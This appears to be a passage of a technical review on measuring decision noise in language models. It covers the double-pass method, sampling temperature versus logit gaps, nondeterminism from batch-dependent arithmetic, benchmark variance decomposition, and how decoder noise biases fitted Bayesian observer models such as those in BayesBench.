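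Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found a similar pattern in commercial models. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" 45% of the time, it did so in 2 of 100 calls. The rate of "1" answers jumped from near zero to near 100% as the requested probability passed one half. Setting the temperature to 2, the maximum, had essentially no effect. The seven other models they tested showed the same jump.

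Giving the models a random number generator largely solved the problem in Foster's task. With it, Gemma 4 chose the less likely letter in 663 of 3,840 decisions, compared with an expected 666. This mixture of choices should persist under greedy decoding, because the randomness enters through the text the network reads. If an experimenter reused the same random number on the second pass, that number would count as external noise and the answer should repeat.

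### Consistent but arbitrary choices

Foster's other experiment used matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. He wrote 12 versions of each prompt that differed only in the actions' letter labels and order. With one set of payoffs, Gemma 4 chose a particular action in 39.8% of its immediate answers at a temperature of 1. That figure alone is consistent with the model tossing a slightly biased coin for each answer, in which case two answers would match about 52% of the time.

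Across the separate versions, however, the share choosing that action ranged from 2.5% to 97.5%, and two answers to the same version would match 81% of the time on average. Greedy decoding would presumably raise this to 100%. The model would then choose the action whenever its letter was Q, when its letter was J and came first, or when its letter was W and came second. It would never choose the action when its letter was F, K or Z.

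This behaviour is repeatable but hard to call maximising, since the letters have no bearing on the payoffs. The double-pass method would treat the effect of the letters as evidence from the stimulus. Entering 81% agreement into the formula for an observer at chance gives an apparent noise ratio of about 0.46, lower than most human values. This ratio would correctly suggest that little of the variation across versions comes from the sampler, but it would not show whether the model had a sensible reason for its choices.

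Both studies suggest that irrelevant details have the most influence when nothing else favours either answer. When the payoffs were balanced and Gemma 4 reasoned before choosing, it picked the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies in one role. Each action's overall share was exactly 50% only because Foster reversed the order in half of the prompts. Yang and Zhang found that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" far more often than "moon" when the prompt requested each word half the time. When they lowered the requested probability of "sun" to 49%, the model stopped choosing it, even when the prompt listed it first.

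These preferences work as tie-breakers. A person without a strong preference may choose differently each time, but a network always computes some logit gap between the options, and a tie-breaker can make that gap large even when the network is indifferent about the payoffs.

### Sharpening by post-training

Post-training is further training that teaches a text-predicting network to follow instructions or solve problems. Suppose it doubles every logit gap and changes nothing else. If the network was calibrated beforehand, then at $d' = 1$ and a temperature of 1, accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, agreement rises from 60% to 72%, and the apparent noise ratio falls from 1.7 to 0.85. Halving the temperature produced the same figures in the first table.

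The network would look less noisy and more capable, although it had learned nothing new about which answers were correct. Greedy decoding would reveal this, because its accuracy would be 69% both before and after post-training. If post-training also taught the network more about which answers were correct, some greedy answers would change.

Pinhanez and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B was about as consistent at a temperature of 1 as the untuned version was at 0.3, which fits this account. Instruction tuning would have this effect if it roughly tripled the gaps, although it may also have changed the model's preferred answers.

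Yang and Zhang suspect that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to benchmark questions, discourages mixing. This is plausible because a model rewarded only for accuracy does best by putting all its probability on the answer most likely to be correct. However, they did not compare the same models before and after this training, so their results do not show when the tendency arose.

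### Separating the gap from the temperature

An analyst who knows neither the gap nor the temperature can't distinguish sharpening from a cooler decoder. The probability of each answer depends only on $\Delta/T$, so multiplying $\Delta$ and $T$ by the same positive number leaves every probability unchanged. Expected accuracy, expected agreement and the expected results of any extra passes also stay the same. The same holds for more than two answers, because the softmax divides every logit by $T$.

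When the temperature is unknown, an analyst can still compare logit gaps or temperatures, but cannot find the absolute value of either. If the model answers A to one prompt 70% of the time and to another 84% of the time at the same temperature, the second logit gap is about twice the first. If the rate of A on a single prompt rises from 70% to 84% after a vendor updates the decoder, and the network has not changed, the temperature has fallen by about half.

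Knowing the temperature $T$ removes this ambiguity, since multiplying the log odds of the sampled answers by $T$ gives the gap. Sampling at two known temperatures also provides a check, because the log odds should double when the temperature halves. If they do not, truncation, residual randomness or several spellings of an answer may be affecting the results.

Token probabilities give the gap without sampling. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) used them for choices between two moral scenarios. It labelled the options "1" and "2" so that a single token would express the choice, set the temperature to 1, and rescaled the two tokens' probabilities to sum to one.

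An experimenter can also estimate an unknown temperature by comparing token probabilities with sampled answers. Suppose the probabilities imply log odds of 0.85 for answer A at a temperature of 1, but the model answers A in 425 of 500 samples. The log odds of the samples are 1.73, so the temperature must be about 0.49, with a standard error of about 0.04. An experimenter would need this kind of check if an interface ignored the requested temperature.

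Neither the gap nor the temperature shows whether the model is matching *accurate* probabilities. That requires a comparison with $L$, the log odds that the evidence justifies. If the network's gaps are $k$ times too large, so that $\Delta = kL$, the log odds of its sampled answers are

$$\log\frac{p_A}{p_B}=\frac{k}{T}\,L$$

The model matches when $k/T = 1$ and approaches maximising as $k/T$ becomes large. A network whose gaps are twice as large as they should be ($k = 2$) would match perfectly at a temperature of 2. To estimate $k$, the experimenter must know the gaps and either calculate $L$ from the task's rules or estimate it from how often the answers are correct over many items.

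### Calibration and choice in recent models

In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed models a sequence of letters, one at a time, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. They measured loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer at a temperature of 1. A model that always gave each answer a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

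When seven post-trained models answered without written reasoning, their average loss was close to 0.69 and exceeded it in all but the two easiest conditions. A calibrated network's expected loss in a two-choice task is at most 0.69, which is the loss from giving each answer a probability of 0.5. This suggests that at least some of the models gave too much probability to wrong answers. The fixed-spread network in the second table also does this on hard items. Its calculated loss rises from 0.64 at $d' = 1$ to 0.84 at $d' = 0.5$.

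The models may be overconfident in this task because of how they used the evidence. Xue and colleagues found that direct answers depended too heavily on the last few letters, so a model could have a large gap in favour of the wrong letter. Multiplying all its gaps by a constant would not correct that mistake.

A follow-up experiment suggests that consistency can rise without further training. Models played ten games in one conversation and learned after each game whether their decision had been correct. Over the ten games, the loss increased, but the probabilities the decoder sampled from became more concentrated. A double-pass test late in the conversation would probably have found higher agreement and a lower noise ratio than one at the start, even though the models were assigning less probability to the correct answers. Xue and colleagues caution that "more confident" here refers only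 to this concentration and is not a measurement of calibration.

Whether a model appears to match or maximise also depends on the task. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) found large differences between models in a coin-flipping task designed to separate random from deterministic choices. In the same study's life expectancy task, all the models behaved randomly and converged on similar distributions. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) estimated choice consistency in a task with coloured boxes and found that DeepSeek and one GPT model were highly deterministic, while people and the other models varied more. All the models exaggerated probabilities more than people did.

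*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* comes closest to estimating $k/T$ directly. In its task, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others show red half the time. The player tries some buttons and then names the one that favours red. Because the rules are known, the colours the player has seen determine the correct probability that each button is the one favouring red. The behavioural model multiplies the log probabilities by a sharpness parameter to model the player's final choice. If the player weighs all the evidence equally and has no favourite button, a value of 1 means posterior probability matching and an infinite value means maximising.

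The fitted sharpness of people's choices was 1.71. With extended reasoning, the eight language models tested had values between 1.60 and 2.06, all much closer to probability matching than to the 10.5 fitted to an agent that always chose the most probable button. With low reasoning effort, their values ranged from 0.25 to 1.71. GPT-5 went from 0.67 with low effort to 2.06 with extended reasoning. Another 19 open-weight models fell into three groups: reasoning models, models that wrote out their steps unprompted, and models that answered with one token. This grouping explained 59% of the variation in sharpness, while size explained 15%. The result fits the idea that post-training sharpens choices, but models trained to reason also wrote more before they answered, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

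The behavioural model has no separate term for temperature, so a sharpness value of 2 could come from a calibrated network sampled at temperature 0.5 or from a network with doubled gaps sampled at 1. The fit could also return a low sharpness value for a network that always chose the button it considered most probable but misjudged the probabilities. Such a network would sometimes name a button that the evidence did not favour, and the fit could treat those choices as random.

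A second pass could distinguish between these two explanations. If the experimenter repeated the final question with the same history of colours, a maximiser that misjudged the evidence would name the same wrong button again, whereas a model that sampled from accurate probabilities would often change its answer.

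## What counts as the same trial for a person and for a model

The double-pass method can show whether a model repeats its mistakes only if both passes present the same trial. Two trials are the same if everything that affects the decision variable stays the same, apart from the noise the experimenter wants to measure. An experimenter can show a person the same image twice but cannot restore the person's earlier state. A language model's weights do not change, but the text before the question, the wording of the question and the order in which the server does its arithmetic can differ between passes.

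### What people carry over between passes

The readers in the lexical decision study had weeks of practice between blocks 1 and 50. Diependaele and colleagues report that the readers became slightly faster, and that their accuracy rose by 5% on words but fell by 2% on non-words. This suggests that they had become more willing to answer "word" rather than better at telling words from non-words. If the changes were in percentage points and centred on the study's average accuracies (84% for words and 94% for non-words), sensitivity ($d'$) rose only from 2.54 to 2.58, while the criterion for answering "word" shifted by about 0.19 standard deviations of the decision variable.

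A shift between passes lowers agreement, so the double-pass method counts it as internal noise. An observer at chance with no internal noise would change 7.6% of answers after a shift of this size, which gives an apparent noise ratio of 0.17. The effect is much smaller if the observer is noisy. With a true ratio of 0.6, the same shift lowers agreement by 0.7 percentage points and raises the estimate to 0.63.

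Memory, by contrast, makes the estimated noise too low. Suppose an observer at chance has a noise ratio of 1, but recognises a tenth of the repeated trials and repeats the earlier answers. Agreement between passes rises from 66.7% to 70%, and the estimated ratio falls to 0.84. A longer interval between passes makes recognition less likely but leaves more time for learning and for changes in the dividing line.

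Laboratories run the second pass in different ways, a choice that Hasan, Joosten and Neri examined in a 2012 paper. In *Object segmentation controls image reconstruction from natural scenes*, observers judged 50 trials and then the same 50 in a new random order within the same block. In *Visual Noise Effect on Contour Integration and Gaze Allocation*, participants repeated blocks on a different day with the trials in their original order. Shuffling prevents people from recognising a sequence, but it also changes which trial precedes each one. Keeping the order preserves the preceding stimulus, though the person may answer it differently the second time.

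In Drugowitsch and colleagues' card task, the time between repetitions did not significantly affect the balance of systematic and random error. But long sequences of similar patterns are hard to remember, so this result may not apply to more distinctive stimuli.

### A fresh call and a continued conversation

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, whereas a language model can answer the same question repeatedly and independently. The model's answers are independent if each question starts a new conversation and the software adds no stored notes about the user. The model then has no record of the first pass to learn from, and it cannot tire.

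If the experimenter instead asks all the questions in one conversation, the prompt for the seventh question also contains the first six questions and the model's answers to them. If the decoder samples A on the third question in the first pass but B in the second, the network reads a different prompt for the seventh question, and its logits may change. Random variation in one answer thus becomes part of the stimulus for later questions. In Xue and colleagues' ten-game conversations, the model's probabilities became more concentrated from game to game, which shows that earlier trials can affect later ones.

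Adding the second pass to the end of the first would be worse, because the model could read its earlier answers, like a person retaking the test with a complete written record of the first pass.

An experimenter who needs earlier trials in the prompt can still repeat a trial exactly. They can save the transcript of the first pass and, on the second, place the same history before each question, including the model's original answers. Only the answer to the current question is then new. An experiment with a rolling context of earlier trials, such as Ma and colleagues' BayesBench, would need this procedure. If the second conversation runs freely instead, the measurement also includes the effect of each random answer on all the later ones.

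### Different answers at temperature zero

With greedy decoding, repeating a trial exactly should produce an identical answer. Mistral Large was not fully consistent at a temperature of zero in tests by Nowak and colleagues, although they describe that setting as removing randomness entirely. The remaining variation comes from the arithmetic that produces the logits.

Computers store most fractional numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. If a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 has no effect either. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102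 different totals.

The operations that compute a language model's logits normally add numbers in a fixed order, as long as the batch size stays the same. When He and colleagues repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, every result was identical down to the last bit. They reject the common explanation that a model's outputs are inconsistent because the processor does many additions at once and combines them in whatever order they finish.

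A batch is a group of requests that a server processes together. To keep the processor busy, the software divides long sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of addition. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. The server would give the same outputs if it received the same set of requests again, but a user controls only one of those requests, so the changes look random to that user.

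Horace He and colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at a temperature of zero. They got 80 different completions of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

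The rate of agreement calculated from these counts depends heavily on how much of the output is treated as the answer. Two runs would choose the same birthplace wording 98.4% of the time, but at most about 7% of pairs could match over the full 1,000 tokens. A small numerical difference changes the output only where two tokens have nearly equal logits. Such near-ties are common in a long text, and the first changed token alters the input for every later token.

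The remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. He and colleagues rewrote the three operations that involve long sums (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention), and all 1,000 completions became identical. The change made the system slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of this remedy in SGLang, a widely used inference engine. *GYROval* (2026) says such settings reduce throughput by roughly 33% and notes that commercial interfaces do not guarantee determinism.

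This residual randomness may violate the assumption that internal noise is new on every pass. If an experimenter runs both passes at a quiet time, the server may use the same batch sizes and produce the same rounding errors. The two passes would then agree more often than passes run at different times of day, much as a shared drift raises agreement in people. Caching could also make the two passes differ. He and colleagues explain that the order of addition can depend on how the software divides up a prompt, including whether it has stored part of the prompt from an earlier request. A server could therefore process a question slightly differently the second time because it stored part of the prompt the first time, although the network itself keeps nothing from the first pass.

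### Background temperature

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, express residual randomness as a temperature. They imagine an ideal system with no numerical variation and find the temperature at which its outputs would vary as much as the real system's do at zero. This equivalent temperature, $T_n(I)$, depends on the inference environment $I$, which includes the batch size, the hardware and the numerical precision. The background temperature is its average over environments:

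$$T_{bg} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[T_n(I)\right]$$

No ideal version of a commercial model is available, so Messina and Scotta used small open-weight models as references. They ran 200 general-knowledge questions on one of them, SmolLM3-3B, 32 times each at every temperature on a grid from 0 to 1, with answers limited to 32 tokens. For each question, they recorded the share of answers identical to the most common one. They then sent the same questions to GPT-4.1 nano 100 times each at a temperature of zero, and looked for the reference temperature whose distribution of shares was most similar to GPT-4.1 nano's.

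The closest match was at 0.05. With a different reference model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was at 0.10. Messina and Scotta averaged the two results and repeated the procedure for three other models with the first 30 questions.

| Model | Average estimate | Llama 3.2 as reference | SmolLM3 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.065 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
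| Grok 3 mini | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These values are small compared with ordinary sampling temperatures. For a set of two-choice prompts whose logit gaps have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, about 3% of answers would change between passes at a temperature of 0.075, and about 30% at a temperature of 1.

The estimates are also rough. The estimate for GPT-4.1 nano differed by a factor of two depending on the reference model, because the same temperature has less effect on a model with wider logit gaps. Messina and Scotta measured similarity with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. Two samples of 30 questions from the same distribution can differ by as much as 0.35 by chance, so the estimates for the other three models could easily be wrong by a few hundredths. For the same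 reason, the estimate of zero for Claude Sonnet 4 means only that its answers to 30 questions never changed. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *GYROval*, results at a temperature of zero "will not be fully deterministic".

A background temperature is most useful as a summary of how much a service's outputs vary. It does not show that the variation behaves like sampling. Sampling adds independent noise at every token, whereas two requests in identical batches receive identical logits. The intercept of the calibration line derived earlier would measure the same variation in the model's own logits, without needing a reference model.

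### When the temperature cannot be set

The calibration line and a greedy second pass both require setting the temperature, which vendors increasingly don't allow, as with GPT-5 nano and Claude Opus 4.7. The restriction began with earlier reasoning models. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) tested its models at temperatures of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 but had to leave out o1 because OpenAI did not allow users to change that model's temperature in October 2024.

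Software that rejects a request for temperature zero does less harm than software that silently ignores it. After an error message, the experimenter knows that only the default temperature is available and can plan two sampled passes. Without one, the experimenter may attribute all the variation to the randomness that remains at temperature zero, even though the passes were sampled at the default temperature.

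A short test can reveal this before the main experiment. Suppose a prompt produces answer A in about 70% of calls at the default temperature. The experimenter sends it 20 more times, requesting a temperature of zero. If the service still samples at the default temperature, the chance that all 20 answers match is less than 1 in 1,000, so 20 identical answers are good evidence that the setting works. A split close to 70–30 suggests the setting had no effect, while one or two changed answers could be residual randomness.

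If one model answers greedily and another samples at a fixed temperature of 1, a difference in their agreement between passes is weak evidence of a difference between the networks. Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving out models that don't allow the chosen temperature, but they then compare fewer models. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), for example, repeated its main experiment at a temperature of zero only with the models that allowed it.

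In that experiment, setting the temperature to zero removed the sampler's contribution, so all the remaining variation between simulated participants came from ten input configurations. Simulating more participants with the same ten inputs would add almost no information. Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, still learned about as well as people on average, but its individual results fell into two groups.

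### Items, wordings and repeated runs

Wang divides the variation in a model's test scores into two parts. Data variance comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and prediction variance comes from different answers to the same question. For a model $A$ answering question $x$ with random seed $\epsilon$,

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A]=\operatorname{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big]+\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

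In a two-choice task, accuracy ($P_C$) and agreement ($P_A$) are enough to calculate both prediction variance and data variance. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, its score on that question has variance $p(1-p)$, and two answers differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. Prediction variance is therefore half the rate of disagreement, or $(1-P_A)/2$. Subtracting this from the total variance, $P_C(1-P_C)$, gives the data variance.

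For the observer with 76% accuracy and 74.7% agreement, the total variance is 0.182, made up of 0.127 prediction variance and 0.056 data variance. About 69% of the variance in scores comes from differences between repeated runs, even though this observer's internal and external noise are equal. The two measures differ because the noise ratio describes the decision variable, while Wang's division applies to right and wrong answers. Wang's division has the advantage of not assuming normal distributions.

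Greedy decoding does not eliminate the total variance and may only move it from runs to questions. *GYROval* cites an example by Miller in which the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4 when the temperature falls from 1 to 0. This happens when the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At a temperature of 1, the variance between questions (data variance) is 1/12 and the variance between runs (prediction variance) is 1/6. Greedy decoding turns every probability above one half into 1 and every other probability into 0, so the whole 1/4 becomes data variance.

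Wang measured prediction noise and data noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models, using the difference between the two models' scores on the same questions. Prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from repeated answers. For successive versions of two models in training, tested on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was about one-sixth.

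Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adds the wording of the prompt as a separate source of variation. His full model also includes the temperature, the choice of model and several interactions. For one model at one temperature, the main terms in the variance of an average score $\hat\theta$ are

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{\sigma^2_{item}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{word}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{item\times word}}{NV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{run}}{NVR}$$

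where $N$ is the number of items, $V$ the number of wordings and $R$ the number of runs for each combination. The interaction term represents wordings that help on some items and hurt on others.

He applied the full model to two benchmarks. In AILuminate, a safety benchmark, three language models judged 141 responses, with up to five wordings and eight runs. In MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, models answered under four wordings, and he scored their answers against the answer key.

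| Source of variance in the average score | AILuminate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Items within categories | 20.8% | 72.2% |
| Choice of judge, or of model tested | 43.8% | 6.7% |
| Item × judge, or item × model tested | 16.7% | 10.5% |
| Wording | under 0.5% alone, 12.4% in combination with judge | 2.7% for all wording terms |

Wang's and Messing's results seem to contradict each other because the two analyses measure different things. Wang compares two models on the same questions, which cancels much of the difficulty the questions have in common and makes the prediction noise stand out. Messing found that repeated runs contributed less than 0.5% on AILuminate, but his percentages describe an average over many calls, which makes each run's contribution very small. He notes that variation between runs was large for individual items.

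His estimates for separate hazard categories give a better idea of agreement. The variance between runs ranged from 0.001 for specialised advice to 0.033 for sex crimes. The judgements were binary, so the expected disagreement between two runs is twice the variance, or 0.2% for specialised advice and 6.6% for sex crimes. A low percentage in the table therefore does not mean every item received consistent answers.

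The best design for estimating an average score is a poor one for measuring internal noise. To estimate the average, Messing recommends adding new questions first and then new wordings. On MMLU, asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as this allocation. But only repeated runs with an unchanged prompt can show how consistent the answers are.

Wording contributed little to the variance on MMLU, where accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, partly because Messing kept the task, answer format and level of reasoning the same across wordings. Other studies he cites found much larger effects, including a spread of 76 percentage points in accuracy from formatting alone. The variance from wording depends on how different the experimenter makes the wordings, just as the external noise in a visual experiment depends on the contrast of the speckle.

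### Rewording as external or internal noise

Wang includes prompt formatting among the possible sources of prediction noise, whereas Messing separates wording from repeated runs. Messing's separation is more useful for a double-pass experiment because the wording is part of the network's input, which the experimenter can save and present again. Variation in wording is therefore external noise, provided that each question keeps the same wording on the second pass.

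Suppose a question has two wordings with the same meaning. The model's logit for answer A is 1.5 higher than its logit for B with the first wording, and 0.5 lower with the second. Under greedy decoding, the model always answers A to the first and B to the second. If the experimenter picks a wording at random and reuses it on the second pass, the answers always match, but if the experimenter picks again at random for the second pass, they match half the time. At a temperature of 1, the answers match 62% of the time with the same wording and 52% of the time with a new random choice.

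In the second design, the wording changes between passes, so the double-pass calculation counts its effect as internal noise. The next table shows the result for a set of questions whose logit gaps have a standard deviation of 2. Rewording adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 1, and the temperature is 1. The values come from the equations for added noise, not from an experiment.

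| Design | External noise | Internal noise | Noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed wording throughout | 2.00 | 1.81 | 0.91 |
| A random wording for each question, reused on the second pass | 2.24 | 1.81 | 0.81 |
| A new random wording for each question on each pass | 2.00 | 2.07 | 1.04 |

The network and the decoder are the same in all three rows. An experimenter who used the last design could report a noisier model than an experimenter who used the second, even though only the handling of the prompts differed.

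A third pass would separate the two sources if each question had the same wording on the first two passes and a new wording on the third. The correlation between the decision variables is about 0.60 for the first two passes and 0.48 for the first and third. The difference, 0.12, is the share of total variance that comes from wording. At chance accuracy, these correlations correspond to agreement of 70.6% and 66.0%, and 500 questions would probably be too few to measure that 4.6-point difference reliably. Token probabilities, where available, would give a more precise estimate.

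Rewording the question on each pass is reasonable if the aim is to learn how consistent a service appears to users, who rarely phrase a question exactly the same way. But the resulting disagreement should not count as noise in the model, because it would remain even with greedy decoding and identical arithmetic.

If the entire second pass uses one new wording, that wording may shift every logit gap in the same direction, like the readers' shift towards answering "word". An analyst can check for this by counting how many answers changed from A to B and how many from B to A. Independent noise should make the two counts about equal, while a common shift makes one larger.

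## Noise terms in behavioural models fitted to language models

The double-pass method estimates noise by comparing two answers to the same trial. A fitted behavioural model needs only one pass. The analyst writes an equation for the average answer and adds a noise term for everything the equation leaves unexplained. That term therefore includes any unexplained mistake that the observer would repeat every time.

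For a language model that answers with a number, the fitted variance divides roughly into two parts:

$$\sigma_{dec}^2\approx\sigma_{sample}^2+\sigma_{misfit}^2$$

The fitted response noise $\sigma_{dec}$ satisfies $\sigma_{dec}^2 = \sigma_{sample}^2 + \sigma_{misfit}^2$, where $\sigma_{sample}$ is the standard deviation of repeated answers to the same prompt and $\sigma_{misfit}$ is the typical distance between the language model's average answer to a prompt and the fitted equation's prediction. Suppose an analyst finds $\sigma_{dec} = 0.10$ for answers between 0 and 1, and the answers from two passes through identical prompts differ by 0.085 (root mean square). Half the square of that difference is 0.0036, so $\sigma_{sample}$ is 0.06. The remaining variance is 0.0064, which gives a $\sigma_{misfit}$ of 0.08, so most of the apparent noise variance would recur on every pass.

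### BayesBench

BayesBench, which Ma and colleagues released in December 2025, adapts four tasks from research on how people estimate magnitudes. A model estimates the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lines' lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, or the duration of a conversation from part of its transcript. The first three tasks have text, image and combined versions. In the text versions, typed characters represent the lines and a written description represents the path.

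The nine models were GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama-4 Maverick, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B, Mistral 24B, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Phi 4 Multimodal and Gemma 3 4B. Ma and colleagues told them to return only a number and fixed the temperature at 0.7. They could not turn off GPT-5 Mini's reasoning, so they set it to the lowest level. The temperature setting may not have applied to that model, because *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) reports that two related OpenAI models accept only a temperature of 1. Every prompt also contained earlier trials from the same session, including the model's answers to them.

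Ma and colleagues fitted three main observer models. In all of them, the answer $y_t$ on trial $t$ comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{dec}$. If $x_t$ is the true value, the means are

$$\text{Linear:}\quad \mu_t = w x_t + b$$

$$\text{Static Bayesian:}\quad \mu_t = (1-w_p)\,x_t + w_p\,\mu_p$$

$$\text{Sequential Bayesian:}\quad \mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + K_t\,(x_t-\mu_{t-1})$$

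The static observer mixes the true value with a fixed prior belief, $\mu_p$, such as the middle of the range. It gives the prior a weight of $w_p = \tau_p/(\tau_p+\tau_x)$, where $\tau_p$ and $\tau_x$ are the precisions (inverse variances) of the prior and the measurement. A larger weight pulls answers towards the middle, as also happens in people. The sequential observer, a Kalman filter, starts from its previous estimate and moves a fraction $K_t$ of the way towards the current value.

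Ma and colleagues compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. They converted AIC differences into relative likelihoods and compared the best Bayesian observer with the best non-Bayesian one. But a static observer's average answers always lie on a straight line, which a linear observer can reproduce exactly. Among the basic versions, only the sequential observer can fit better than a line, so evidence for Bayesian behaviour amounts to evidence that earlier trials affect later answers. Variants that use logarithms or rescale the output complicate the comparison.

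Ma and colleagues' Bayesian Consistency Score tests whether a model's prior weight rises when it should, since a good fit in one condition does not prove Bayesian behaviour. They told models that the data were noisy, gave them the range of earlier values, blurred the images by a constant or increasing amount, or extended the history to 20 trials. Each change scores +1 if the fitted prior weight rises or stays the same, −1 if it falls, and 0 if it exceeds 0.9, because the model's responses then barely depend on the stimulus. Five changes in three tasks give a total between −15 and 15.

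GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o had errors no higher than those of human participants. More accurate models generally showed more evidence of Bayesian behaviour, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the main exception. Telling a model the range of earlier values greatly reduced the evidence for the sequential observer, and a deliberately misleading range increased errors. Llama-4 Maverick had the highest overall score, which averages accuracy, consistency and skill at combining text with images. GPT-5 Mini was very accurate but combined text and images poorly.

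### The weight given to the prior

The fitted prior weight is one minus the slope of a line through the answers. Sampling noise that is equally likely to raise or lower an answer leaves the expected slope unchanged but makes the estimate less precise. With 100 trials, true values with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a $\sigma_{dec}$ of 0.10, the standard error of the prior weight is 0.05. If the decoder contributes half the variance, removing its noise would reduce that error to 0.035.

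The consistency score is more vulnerable because it uses only the sign of each change. Suppose each manipulation raises the true prior weight by 0.05. The estimated change is positive 76% of the time with the larger standard error and 84% with the smaller one. Over 15 comparisons, the expected score is 7.8 with the decoder's noise and 10.2 without it, although the true change is the same. Noisier models will therefore tend to score closer to zero, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and consistency.

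Chance can also produce a moderate score. If none of the manipulations had an effect, the total would have a standard deviation of about 4.8, after accounting for comparisons that share a baseline. The published scores include fractions, which suggests that they are averages over resampled data. Such averaging would reduce the standard deviation to about 3.0. With either standard deviation, the totals for GPT-5 Mini (11.9) and Llama-4 Maverick (10.9) are unlikely to be due to chance, but those for Mistral 24B (1.6) and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (0.7) could easily be.

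Sampling noise also weakens the evidence from AIC. Suppose two observers have the same number of parameters, but one is correct and the other's predictions are off by 0.02 on a typical trial. Over 100 trials with a response noise of 0.05, the expected difference in AIC is about 15, and the correct observer's share of the likelihood is above 99.9%. With a response noise of 0.10, the difference is about 4 and the share is 88%. A higher temperature could therefore make a model look less Bayesian without changing its average answers.

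Lopsided noise can bias the prior weight. In the next example, the true value is 0.3 and the prior mean is 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the model answers 0.3 with probability 50%, 0.4 with probability 20% and 0.5 with probability 30%. For a true value of 0.7, the answers are mirrored around 0.5, with the same probabilities. In the table, the decoder chooses each number in a single step.

| Temperature | Average answer when the true value is 0.3 | Fitted prior weight |
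|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Greedy | 0.30 | 0 |

Greedy decoding returns the most likely answer, the mode, and so removes the pull towards the middle. An analyst with only the greedy answers would conclude that the model ignored its prior, although the network gives substantial probability to answers closer to 0.5. The prior weights in BayesBench therefore describe each model at its sampling temperature, and Ma and colleagues' data cannot show whether those weights would change at another temperature.

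### Combining text and images

If text and an image provide independent, unbiased estimates, the weighted average with the smallest error weights each by its reliability, the inverse of its variance:

$$w_{text}=\frac{1/\sigma_{text}^2}{1/\sigma_{text}^2+1/\sigma_{image}^2}$$

For one of their two Bayesian benchmarks, Ma and colleagues take these variances from the model's answers when it receives only the text or only the image, so the variances include sampling noise.

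Suppose the network's estimates have a variance of 0.01 from text and 0.04 from images. The best weight on the text is 100/(100 + 25), or 0.80. If the decoder adds a variance of 0.04 to each kind of answer, the totals are 0.05 and 0.08, and the weight calculated from them falls to about 0.62. The network still has the same information, and when one prompt contains both sources, it can combine them before the decoder adds noise, so its best weight is still 0.80.

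Ma and colleagues also use regression to fit the weight $\alpha$ that best predicts the combined answers from the separate text and image answers, but this does not recover the true weight either. In this example, the decoder's noise in the separate answers biases the fitted $\alpha$ towards one half. If the network's true weight is 0.80, the expected value of the fitted $\alpha$ is again 0.62. The analyst would correctly conclude that the model was weighting its sources well, but would report the wrong weight.

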